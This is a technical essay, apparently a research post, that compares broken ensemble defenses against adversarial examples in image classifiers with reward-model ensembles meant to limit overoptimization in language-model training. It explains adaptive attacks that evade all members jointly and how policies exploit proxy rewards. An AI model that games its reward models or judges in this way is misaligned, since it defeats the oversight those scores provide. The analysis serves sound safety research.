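# Broken Ensemble Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and What They Imply for Combining Reward Models

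## Attacking a classifier and optimizing against a reward

An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of several machine-learning models, called its members, into one. People build ensembles because single models make mistakes and different models often make different ones. Researchers have tried to use this to protect image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. They combined several weak defenses for one classifier and hoped that no altered picture would get past all of them. Developers of language models now do something similar with reward models, which score text in place of human judgment. Training a language model to earn high scores can produce bad texts that score well, and developers hope that requiring several reward models to agree will reduce the number of such texts.

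He, Wei and colleagues (2017) broke three combined defenses for image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. However, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining several reward models almost always worked better than using one. Comparing these results requires some background from both fields.

### How an attack finds its input

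An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that the classifier labels correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, though the two versions can look identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different pictures. This tendency, called transfer, is a problem for ensembles, which depend on their members failing on different inputs.

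The search for such an input uses the same calculus as training, which computes how a classifier's error would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights while the images are held fixed. The attack holds the weights fixed and computes how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step. It uses the gradient to determine whether to make each pixel brighter or darker, then shifts all pixels at once by the same small amount, as described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

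Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of this crude method to the largely linear behavior of neural networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,000 pixel values, with weights of about 0.1 in magnitude. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 3, even though no single pixel changes much.

Stronger attacks take many small steps. One kind looks for the smallest change that works, and He and colleagues write its loss as distortion plus *c* times a misclassification penalty:

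loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and F(x′) is the classifier's raw scores for each class. The distortion ‖x′ − x‖ is the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. The penalty J compares the scores with a label y, which is the true label if the attacker will accept any mistake, or a chosen wrong label if the attacker wants a specific one. J falls as the classifier moves toward the mistake. An optimizer alters x′ step by step to lower the total, and a search over the constant c finds the smallest distortion that still fools the classifier.

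On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color pictures 32 pixels square, He and colleagues needed an L2 distortion of 0.11, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, to fool an undefended network. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a picture, that distortion changes each value by about 0.002, or half of one brightness level on the usual scale of 256.

Projected gradient descent works the other way round: the attacker fixes the permitted distortion first and then makes the error as bad as possible within it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the repeated step as

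x(i+1) = Proj( x(i) + α · g )

where g is the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest, α is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the permitted region if the step has left it. When the limit applies to the largest change to any pixel value, g is the sign of the gradient and Proj simply clips each pixel. The share of test images that a classifier still gets right under such an attack is its robust accuracy, a number that means little without the attack and the distortion limit beside it.

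### What the attacker knows

In a static attack, the attacker runs an existing method against the classifier without its defense, then checks whether the results also get past the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and includes it in the loss. This difference has misled many researchers. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no researchers tested their defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined, because the earlier tests had used adaptive attacks that were too weak.

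Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Some black-box attacks use the model's numerical scores, and others use only its final decision.

An attacker with full access to a defended classifier can still get useless gradients. If the defense rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the rounded version, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack stalls. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and the defense looks strong only because its gradients no longer point towards them. Attackers get around it by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step when they compute the gradient, or by switching to a black-box search.

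### How a policy gains reward

The policy is the model that developers train or sample from to earn a high score. The score may come from a reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade outputs. Either way, the score is a proxy reward, meant to measure true quality. The usual training algorithms use only the score, with no gradient through the reward model, so this is black-box access in the terms of the attack literature.

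Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. This changes the distribution of delivered answers without changing any weights. Researchers measure the shift by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for best-of-n they usually take it to be log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. It comes to about 6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

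Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes an answer more likely if its score is higher than a second network, the value model, predicted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change an output's probability by a large factor in one update.

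*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16.

Both algorithms commonly include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from a reference policy, which is usually the policy's own starting point. PPO subtracts it from the reward, and GRPO puts it directly into the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect as a tilt of the reference policy toward answers with high reward. In symbols, the ideal solution gives an answer y a probability proportional to

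π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where π_ref is the reference policy, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. An answer that starts out a million times less likely than another therefore needs an extra reward of 13.8β to draw level. At β = 0.1 that is 1.4 points of reward, and at β = 0.01 it is 0.14, so a weak penalty rules out very little. DeepSeek set the weight at 0.001 for R1 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which leaves the penalty to limit the pace of change more than the total distance.

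### When the score rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model, and later work still starts from its design. Human labels cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

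The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. This is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which means four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more preference data also helped. In their setup, a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

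Part of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with high proxy scores would also favor answers with lucky noise. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues found that it did fall, and attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect their GPT-3-generation models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

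Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That is slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In their mathematical model the expected gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

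σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence spent, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Past a certain K, the data are the limit. The bound holds however one fits the proxy, so within this model several reward models fitted to the same comparisons have the same ceiling as one. An ensemble could still get closer to it.

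DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, where a program could check the answers, because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. For general tasks, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

### Rules for combining members

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) defines an aggregation rule as a function that turns several scores into one. The paper combines rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity. In a reward-model ensemble, all members estimate the same quality, and the rule determines the final score when they disagree. The table applies four common rules to two answers, each scored by three members.

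| Rule | Result | Answer A (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | Answer B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | average − λ × variance, here with λ = 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote | accept if most scores exceed 0.5 | accept, 2 of 3 | accept, 3 of 3 |

Suppose A is a poor answer that two members overrate. The mean picks A. The minimum and the penalized mean pick B, though the penalized mean would switch to A at λ = 0.5. Coste and colleagues point out that the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the answer, at the risk of being too cautious. If the third member also gave A a score of 0.9, all three would share the error, and no rule in the table would catch it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already proposed combining rewards by the average or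 the minimum, but warned that some bad behaviors might affect all the rewards together.

The minimum has an exact counterpart in the image literature. One of the defenses that He and colleagues attacked consisted of three detectors of adversarial examples, and it rejected a picture if any of them objected. Write D_j(x) for the output of detector j, with a positive value meaning an objection. The combined detector is then the maximum of the D_j, and it rejects x when that maximum is above zero. Now flip the sign and call R_j(x) = −D_j(x) a reward, so that higher means more acceptable. It follows that

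min R_j(x) = −max D_j(x)

Rejecting an input if any detector flags it is therefore the same rule as taking the lowest reward, except with a cutoff at zero. To get past this rule, an attacker or a policy has to find an output that scores well even with the strictest member of the ensemble.

The two objectives also have a similar form. The attacker minimizes distortion plus c times a penalty for failure, and the policy maximizes reward minus β times a KL divergence. Each objective has a term for success and a penalty for distance from the start, with 1/β in place of c. One difference, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, is that an attacker on a classifier can usually construct any input, while an agent has to bring its input about through its own behavior.

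When a policy trains against several imperfect reward models or judges at once, how much exploitation does the combination prevent, and when does it fail? How much can results from image classifier ensembles, where attackers optimized against every member together, help predict the answer?

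## Three combined defenses broken in 2017

Nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so by 2017 many researchers were trying to detect the altered images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than researchers had believed, even against a static attack. All ten failed against adaptive attacks: five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

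The detector that held up best worked somewhat like an ensemble. It used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units, to run each image through many slightly different networks, and it rejected the image if the predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack mostly failed because their measure of disagreement varied over a range that the optimizer handled badly. They then sampled several fixed versions of the network and lowered all their losses together, which pushed every version toward the same wrong class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see the change. On MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, the distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner considered close to noticeable.

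Several detectors combined might still stop an attacker who can defeat each one alone. He et al. tested this on three combinations. Two had been published before Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, and He et al. built the third from detectors that study had just broken. For each dataset, they drew 100 test images, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the defense and its weights.

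### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) argued that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial examples. It proposed two ways to remove detail, each suited to a different kind of attack. Color-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels.

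The detector runs one classifier on the original picture and on each squeezed version, then compares the class probabilities. Squeezing usually changes the probabilities only a little for an ordinary picture but a lot for an adversarial example. Each pair of versions gets a score from 0 to 2, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The detector rejects the picture if the largest score exceeds a threshold.

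Against eleven static attacks, the best combinations caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They also rejected 4% to 8% of ordinary pictures. A short companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), reported similar success for smoothing alone against Carlini and Wagner's attacks but left adaptive attackers to future work.

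He and colleagues first attacked each squeezer separately. Gradients pass through a median filter, so the attack could treat it as another layer of the network. Smoothing gave no protection. On MNIST, a 3×3 filter lowered the distortion needed to fool the classifier from 1.38 to 1.29, and a 5×5 filter lowered it to 0.61. Rounding was harder to attack because it blocks gradients. He and colleagues ran the optimizer on the network without the rounding step, from many random starting points. After every step they checked whether the rounded version of the current image also fooled the classifier, and kept the image closest to the original that did. The attack needed a distortion of 3.86 on MNIST with rounding to two levels, and 0.945 on CIFAR-10 with rounding to eight levels, compared with 0.214 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network.

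To attack the pair, they ran two copies of the classifier in parallel, one on the image itself and one on its smoothed version, and gave the optimizer gradients from both. The loss rewarded a wrong prediction, similar probabilities across versions and a small distortion. They used the rounded version only to test candidates, not to compute gradients. The attack succeeded on every image. It needed a distortion of 4.76 on MNIST, 23% more than for rounding alone, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, 36% less than for rounding alone. The altered CIFAR-10 images had a lower average score (0.168) than the unaltered ones (0.225), so a stricter threshold would have rejected many unaltered images too.

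It seems odd that adding a second squeezer would make an attack cheaper. He and colleagues pointed out in their conference slides that an attacker on the pair does not have to fool the stronger squeezer completely. Let p be the class probabilities for the original image and q those for the rounded one, with w the wrong class and y the true one. If the score is s, then

q_w − q_y ≥ (p_w − p_y) − s

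When the wrong class wins by more than s on the original image, it also wins on the rounded one. But an image on which it wins by only 0.1 can pass with a score of 0.168 while the classifier still labels the rounded version correctly. An attacker who minimizes distortion looks for such narrow wins. The other possible explanation is that the attack on rounding alone was poor. It relied on luck to find images that still fooled the classifier after rounding, so 0.945 may be too high. He and colleagues did not report how many of their CIFAR-10 images also fooled the rounded branch, a number that would help to separate the two explanations.

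Xu and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by rerunning the attack on their own MNIST network with a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had taken from earlier work. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any mistake counted, and to 24% when the attack had to make the network output the least likely digit. The attack also took about 60 times as long as the ordinary version. Many of the successful images looked suspicious to a person. When Xu and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. However, the attack was designed to minimize L2 distortion, so one designed for the pixel limit might do better.

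They also tried choosing the rounding cutoff at random, which reduced the 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%, though with larger distortions.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, also got past the stricter detector, using attacks that took no account of squeezing. They raised the margin by which the wrong class had to outscore the others, because a more confident mistake is more likely to survive squeezing. At the highest margins, their main attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of MNIST images and on all CIFAR-10 images. But it needed an average distortion of at least 3.8 on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, far more than the 0.601 that He and colleagues reported against the looser threshold. Some of that extra distortion may come from ignoring the squeezers, since an attack that used their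 gradients could have been more precise.

### Specialists and a generalist

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) observed that attacks tend to push each class toward a few wrong classes. An altered image of an automobile, for example, is usually classified as a truck and rarely as a dog. They used the fast gradient sign method on training images to find the common confusions, then built two specialists for each class. One learned only the classes that accounted for at least 80% of that class's confusions, and the other learned only the remaining classes. They also used a generalist that learned all the classes.

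For the ten digits of MNIST, this makes 21 networks. Each digit belongs to exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs and to the generalist, so 11 networks can vote for it. If all 11 do, the system averages only their outputs. Otherwise it averages all 21. Their disagreement should produce low confidence, so the system can reject the image. Abbasi and Gagné tested this on static attacks built against a separate network. The ensemble's confidence was below 0.5 on most of the images that fooled it, while a plain ensemble of five generalists was often more confident in its mistakes.

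An adaptive attacker can work out in advance which 11 networks must agree. He and colleagues picked a random wrong digit y* for each image and minimized

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(F_j(x′), y*)

where the sum runs over the networks F_j that can output y*. The other ten networks drop out, because the voting rule ignores them once the 11 agree. Each step of the optimizer lowers the total, so it can trade a little progress against one network for more against another until all of them give the wrong answer.

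He and colleagues kept only images that the ensemble misclassified with more confidence than it had in ordinary digits, on average above 0.9997. The average distortion was 3.87, compared with 3.65 for a single generalist attacked to a similar level of confidence, so using 21 networks increased the distortion an attacker needed by 6%. The published paper reports success on every image, while the slides report 99%.

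He and colleagues reported a much more favorable figure for this defense in their earlier preprint, from June 2017. The attack needed a distortion of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. That percentage matches a comparison with 1.38, the distortion for an undefended network in the squeezing experiments, where any mistake counted, even without high confidence. In the August version, attacks on the ensemble and the single network had to meet similar requirements, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

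The specialists also did not help in the cases they were designed for. For 33 of the images, the random target was a digit that networks under attack commonly confuse with the true one, and these images needed an average distortion of only 3.06. However, similar digits are probably easier to confuse in any network, and He and colleagues gave no separate baseline for those pairs. A follow-up, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), reported that white-box attacks succeeded considerably less often against specialists than against a single network or a plain ensemble.

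### Three unrelated detectors

Designers had chosen the parts of the first two defenses to complement each other. For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different groups had developed independently, called here the pixel, layer and density detectors, and tested them on CIFAR-10. The pixel detector, from Gong and colleagues, is a separate network trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. The layer detector, from Metzen and colleagues, is a similar network trained on the classifier's inner layers. The density detector, from Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely the training images of each class cluster in the last hidden layer and rejects images that fall in sparse regions.

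The attack folds the classifier and detectors into a single classifier G with one additional class, which stands for "adversarial". Write F(x)_i for the original score of class i among N classes, and D(x) for the largest of the three detector outputs, which is positive if at least one detector flags the image. Then

G(x)_i = F(x)_i for i ≤ N

G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) · max F(x)_i

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 12. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 18 and wins, so G labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 6, and G gives the same label as the original classifier. This works as long as the highest ordinary score is positive. An attacker can run an ordinary attack on G and aim for any wrong class other than the extra class. An image that succeeds fools the classifier and all three detectors.

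Carlini and Wagner had introduced this construction for single detectors. They multiplied by the highest score so that the new class would vary on about the same scale as the others, since otherwise no value of the constant c works well. Because of the maximum, only the detector with the highest output contributes gradients at any point, so the optimizer works on that detector until another has the highest output.

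The combination raised the necessary distortion by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. The paper gives no success rate for this attack, but the slides report 100%. He et al. stated that the distortion was nearly as low as for the strongest single detector, but gave no number. Carlini and Wagner had found that the layer detector alone raised the distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the pixel detector by less than 5%. If those percentages carry over to the new experiment, an attacker needed about a fifth more distortion to defeat all three combined than to defeat the layer detector alone.

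That benefit comes with more false alarms, because the combination rejects every ordinary image that any of its members rejects. He et al. did not report how many ordinary images it rejected. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, the best layer detector they could train rejected 28% of ordinary images, and the pixel detector had to reject 40% of them to catch 70% of static attacks.

He et al. suspected that the transfer of adversarial examples between detectors had made the attacker's task easier. To test this, they built examples against each detector separately and checked how often these also evaded the other two.

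| Built to evade | Evaded pixel detector | Evaded layer detector | Evaded density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The rates run from 18% to 96%, and much of the asymmetry comes from the weakness of the density detector. Carlini and Wagner had found that on CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the original images. Almost any adversarial image evades it, including those built to fool the other two detectors. For the same reason, an attack on the density detector is probably little different from an attack on an undefended network. The 21% and 18% would then be roughly the rates at which the pixel and layer detectors miss a static attack. Carlini and Wagner's layer detector missed 19%, which is consistent with this explanation.

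This leaves the transfer rates of 43% and 51% between the pixel and layer detectors as the best evidence of shared weaknesses. About half of the images that evaded one of these detectors still failed against the other, so an attacker who relied on transfer would often have failed. The joint attack does not need transfer because it optimizes directly for images that evade all three detectors. Even with no transfer, such images could exist slightly further from the original, and the optimizer could find them. An ensemble can stop a joint attack only if every such image is too far from the original to be useful, or at least too hard to find.

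### How much the combinations cost the attacker

The slides summarize the results as changes of +23%, −36%, +6% and +60%. The first two compare feature squeezing with its stronger part, and the last two compare the other combinations with no defense. The table puts all four on the same basis.

| Combination | Dataset | No defense | Stronger squeezer | Combination | Combination relative to no defense |
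|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 3.4 times |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 | 2.8 times |
| Specialists and generalist | MNIST | 3.65 | n/a | 3.87 | 1.06 times |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | n/a | 0.18 | 1.6 times |

By this measure, feature squeezing helped the most, but rounding alone produced most of its gain on MNIST and a larger gain than the full defense on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average of the smallest distortions that one attack found, so it is an upper bound on the true average minimum.

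Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how loose such bounds can be on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a program to prove where the nearest adversarial example lies. Carlini and Wagner's attack came within about 6% or 12% of the true minimum on average, depending on the measure of distortion, but in many cases gradient descent settled on a nearby solution and missed one with 30% or 40% less distortion.

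The error can be much larger when a defense blocks gradients. The preprint describes a second attack on rounding, which searched directly among images that were already rounded. It also fooled the classifier on every MNIST image, but with an average distortion of 7.49 instead of 3.86. If He and colleagues had tried only that attack, rounding would have looked almost twice as strong. A 23% difference between a combination and its stronger part is well within this range of error, so a better attack could shrink or reverse it.

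The evidence is also narrow. Each experiment used at most 100 images, and He and colleagues tested the specialists only on MNIST and the three detectors only on CIFAR-10. They expected larger images to be even easier to attack. Their conclusion became more cautious between the June preprint, where they wrote that combining weak defenses does not "significantly" improve robustness, and the published August paper, where they wrote that it does not "automatically" do so. Meng, Su and colleagues later reported in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that effective ensembles of weak defenses are possible.

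Whether people could see the changes depends on the dataset. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the distortion of 0.18 needed to fool the three detectors changes each value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels, and a distortion of 0.601 changes it by about three. For these images, it is fair to say that the combination forced the attacker to make larger changes, but not visible ones. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 amounts to 43 levels per pixel. He and colleagues called that very small, but Carlini and Wagner had written that people begin to notice changes at 3.81. By that standard, both MNIST combinations forced the attacker to make changes a person might notice, although fooling a single network already took a distortion of 3.65 in the specialist experiment.

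Forcing an attacker to go further matters most when something else limits how far it can go. Xu and colleagues' cap on pixel changes set such a limit for feature squeezing, and a KL penalty could set one for a policy trained against several reward models. An ensemble that makes the policy move 20% further before it can exploit every member would help if training stops within that extra distance, but would only delay exploitation if training continues past it.

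## Ensembles built for diversity and for many resolutions

The detectors that He and colleagues combined in 2017 shared only some of their weaknesses, and later designers tried to build ensembles whose members shared fewer. Some trained the members to disagree, so that an image that fooled one would rarely fool the rest. Others built an ensemble inside a single network and combined its votes with a rule meant to withstand deliberate attacks. Both kinds looked strong in their first tests but lost most of their robust accuracy once other researchers attacked them properly.

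### Training members to disagree

Modern networks classify most ordinary images correctly, so training them to make different mistakes would mean training some of them to be wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by diversifying only the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. An attack has to push one of those classes to the top. If one member's second choice for a dog photo is "car" and another's is "frog", a change that makes the first member answer "car" should have less effect on the second.

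To measure diversity, they take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scale them to a vector of length 1, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix M. Diversity is the determinant of MᵀM, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members whose vectors meet at an angle θ, it comes to 1 − cos²θ. That is 0 when both spread their doubts over the wrong classes in the same way, and 1 when they have no wrong class in common. The adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) regularizer is

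ADP = α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM)

where F is the average of the members' probabilities and H(F) is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Training minimizes the members' usual classification losses minus this quantity.

The diversity term does nothing without the entropy term, because the ideal solution would still put all the probability on the correct class, and the members' predictions would be identical. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, and the diversity term divides those classes among the members. With three members, ten classes and α = 2, Pang and colleagues' formulas imply that each member should ideally give about 59% to the correct class and 14% to each of three wrong ones, with no overlap between members. The division can change from image to image, so a member might give its remaining probability to car, frog and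 ship for one photo of a dog, and to plane, truck and cat for the next.

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of projected gradient descent and a limit of 0.01 on the change to any pixel value. An ordinary ensemble kept 23.4% robust accuracy, and the ADP ensemble kept 48.4%. ADP also slightly raised the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images, although each member became less accurate on its own. The entropy term alone brought robust accuracy to 43.2%, so explicitly rewarding disagreement added only about five points. ADP shapes predictions only on the training images and does not constrain how they change on nearby images, where an attacker searches.

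Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, diversified the members' gradients instead. If two members' errors rise fastest in the same direction, one change can fool both, so they penalized the cosine similarity between members' gradients, using a smooth approximation of the highest value among all pairs. They tested this against attackers who cannot see the weights and must rely on transfer from images built on their own networks. With five networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 0.03, the strongest attack left 50.0% robust accuracy, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about five points. At a limit of 0.09, the advantage shrank to 11.7% against 3.2%. A white-box attacker can use all the gradients at once, and misaligned gradients make this joint attack harder but don't rule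 it out. Even if five gradients of equal length are at right angles to each other, one direction still raises all five errors, each about 45% as fast as its own gradient would.

### Three ensembles under stronger attacks

ADP was one of three ensembles among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. They chose these three because most earlier ensembles had failed and these seemed the strongest available.

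Breaking ADP mostly took longer attacks. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit on how far a pixel could change, so a pixel that started near its original value could reach the limit only if nearly every step moved it the same way. Tripling the step size reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and then three attempts per image to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the ensemble misclassifies and works back toward the original, staying close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. This attack lowered robust accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered it to 0%. All of these figures are for a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

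They had become suspicious partly because ADP seemed to beat a network trained on adversarial examples, by 30.4% to 27.8% at a limit of 0.02. Those two figures come from different attacks. In the original tables, ADP was ahead under one attack (31.0% to 27.8%) and behind under the other (30.4% to 32.8%). A better clue was that attacks starting from the original image often did more damage than nearly identical attacks starting from a random point nearby, which suggested that neither had run long enough.

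Verma and Swami's 2019 ensemble is based on error-correcting codes. Each member makes a yes-or-no prediction about the image, such as whether it belongs to one randomly chosen group of classes. Every class has a codeword, the list of correct predictions for that class, and the ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the members' predictions. A few wrong predictions should therefore not change the result. Verma and Swami reported 57% robust accuracy with perturbations limited to 0.031, and almost 40% with a limit of 0.5.

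The second number cannot be right. An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can then do better than 10% on ten equally common classes. The attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which squeezed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice while computing the loss. They suspected that numerical errors in these steps were ruining the gradients. Removing the unnecessary steps and using a more stable loss reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. Running the attack five times against each of the nine wrong classes reduced it to below 5%.

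EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues (2020), takes a majority vote among three networks, one that stores its numbers at full precision and two that use only two or four bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent against the average. The average is an imperfect target because an attacker needs only two of the three votes and can waste effort on the third. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

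| Ensemble (CIFAR-10) | Original robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Problem with the first evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 | Numerical errors probably spoiled the gradients |
| ADP | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | The attacks stopped too early |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | Only standard attacks, with 40 steps |

The gap for EMPIR is wider than it looks, since a classifier should do better at a smaller perturbation limit. The cause of the gap is also less clear than in the other two cases, because the original evaluation already used an approximate gradient for the low-precision parts, and Tramèr and colleagues did not establish which change to the attack mattered.

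These results show that the published figures were badly wrong, but not that diversity is worthless. Accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit does not measure how large a perturbation an attacker needs to fool the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues did not run the same attacks on ordinary ensembles, so ADP might still have required larger perturbations than those ensembles do.

### Many resolutions and votes from inner layers

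Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, set out to build an "anti-Goodhart ensemble". The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Developers who train a policy against a reward model have the same worry, and Fort drew the connection in a 2024 essay, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*. In both cases, people are trying to pass on a judgment they cannot write down, either about what a picture shows or about what they value. The machine ends up agreeing with them on almost every ordinary case, but the rare disagreements are easy to find by searching. The essay quotes Nicholas Carlini as saying that researchers in adversarial machine learning "wrote over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

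The defense is a single network with several members inside it. It first makes copies of the picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, scales them back to full size and stacks them as one input. It also adds random noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly varies the contrast and color. An attacker therefore needs a change to the picture that works at several scales and still works despite the randomness.

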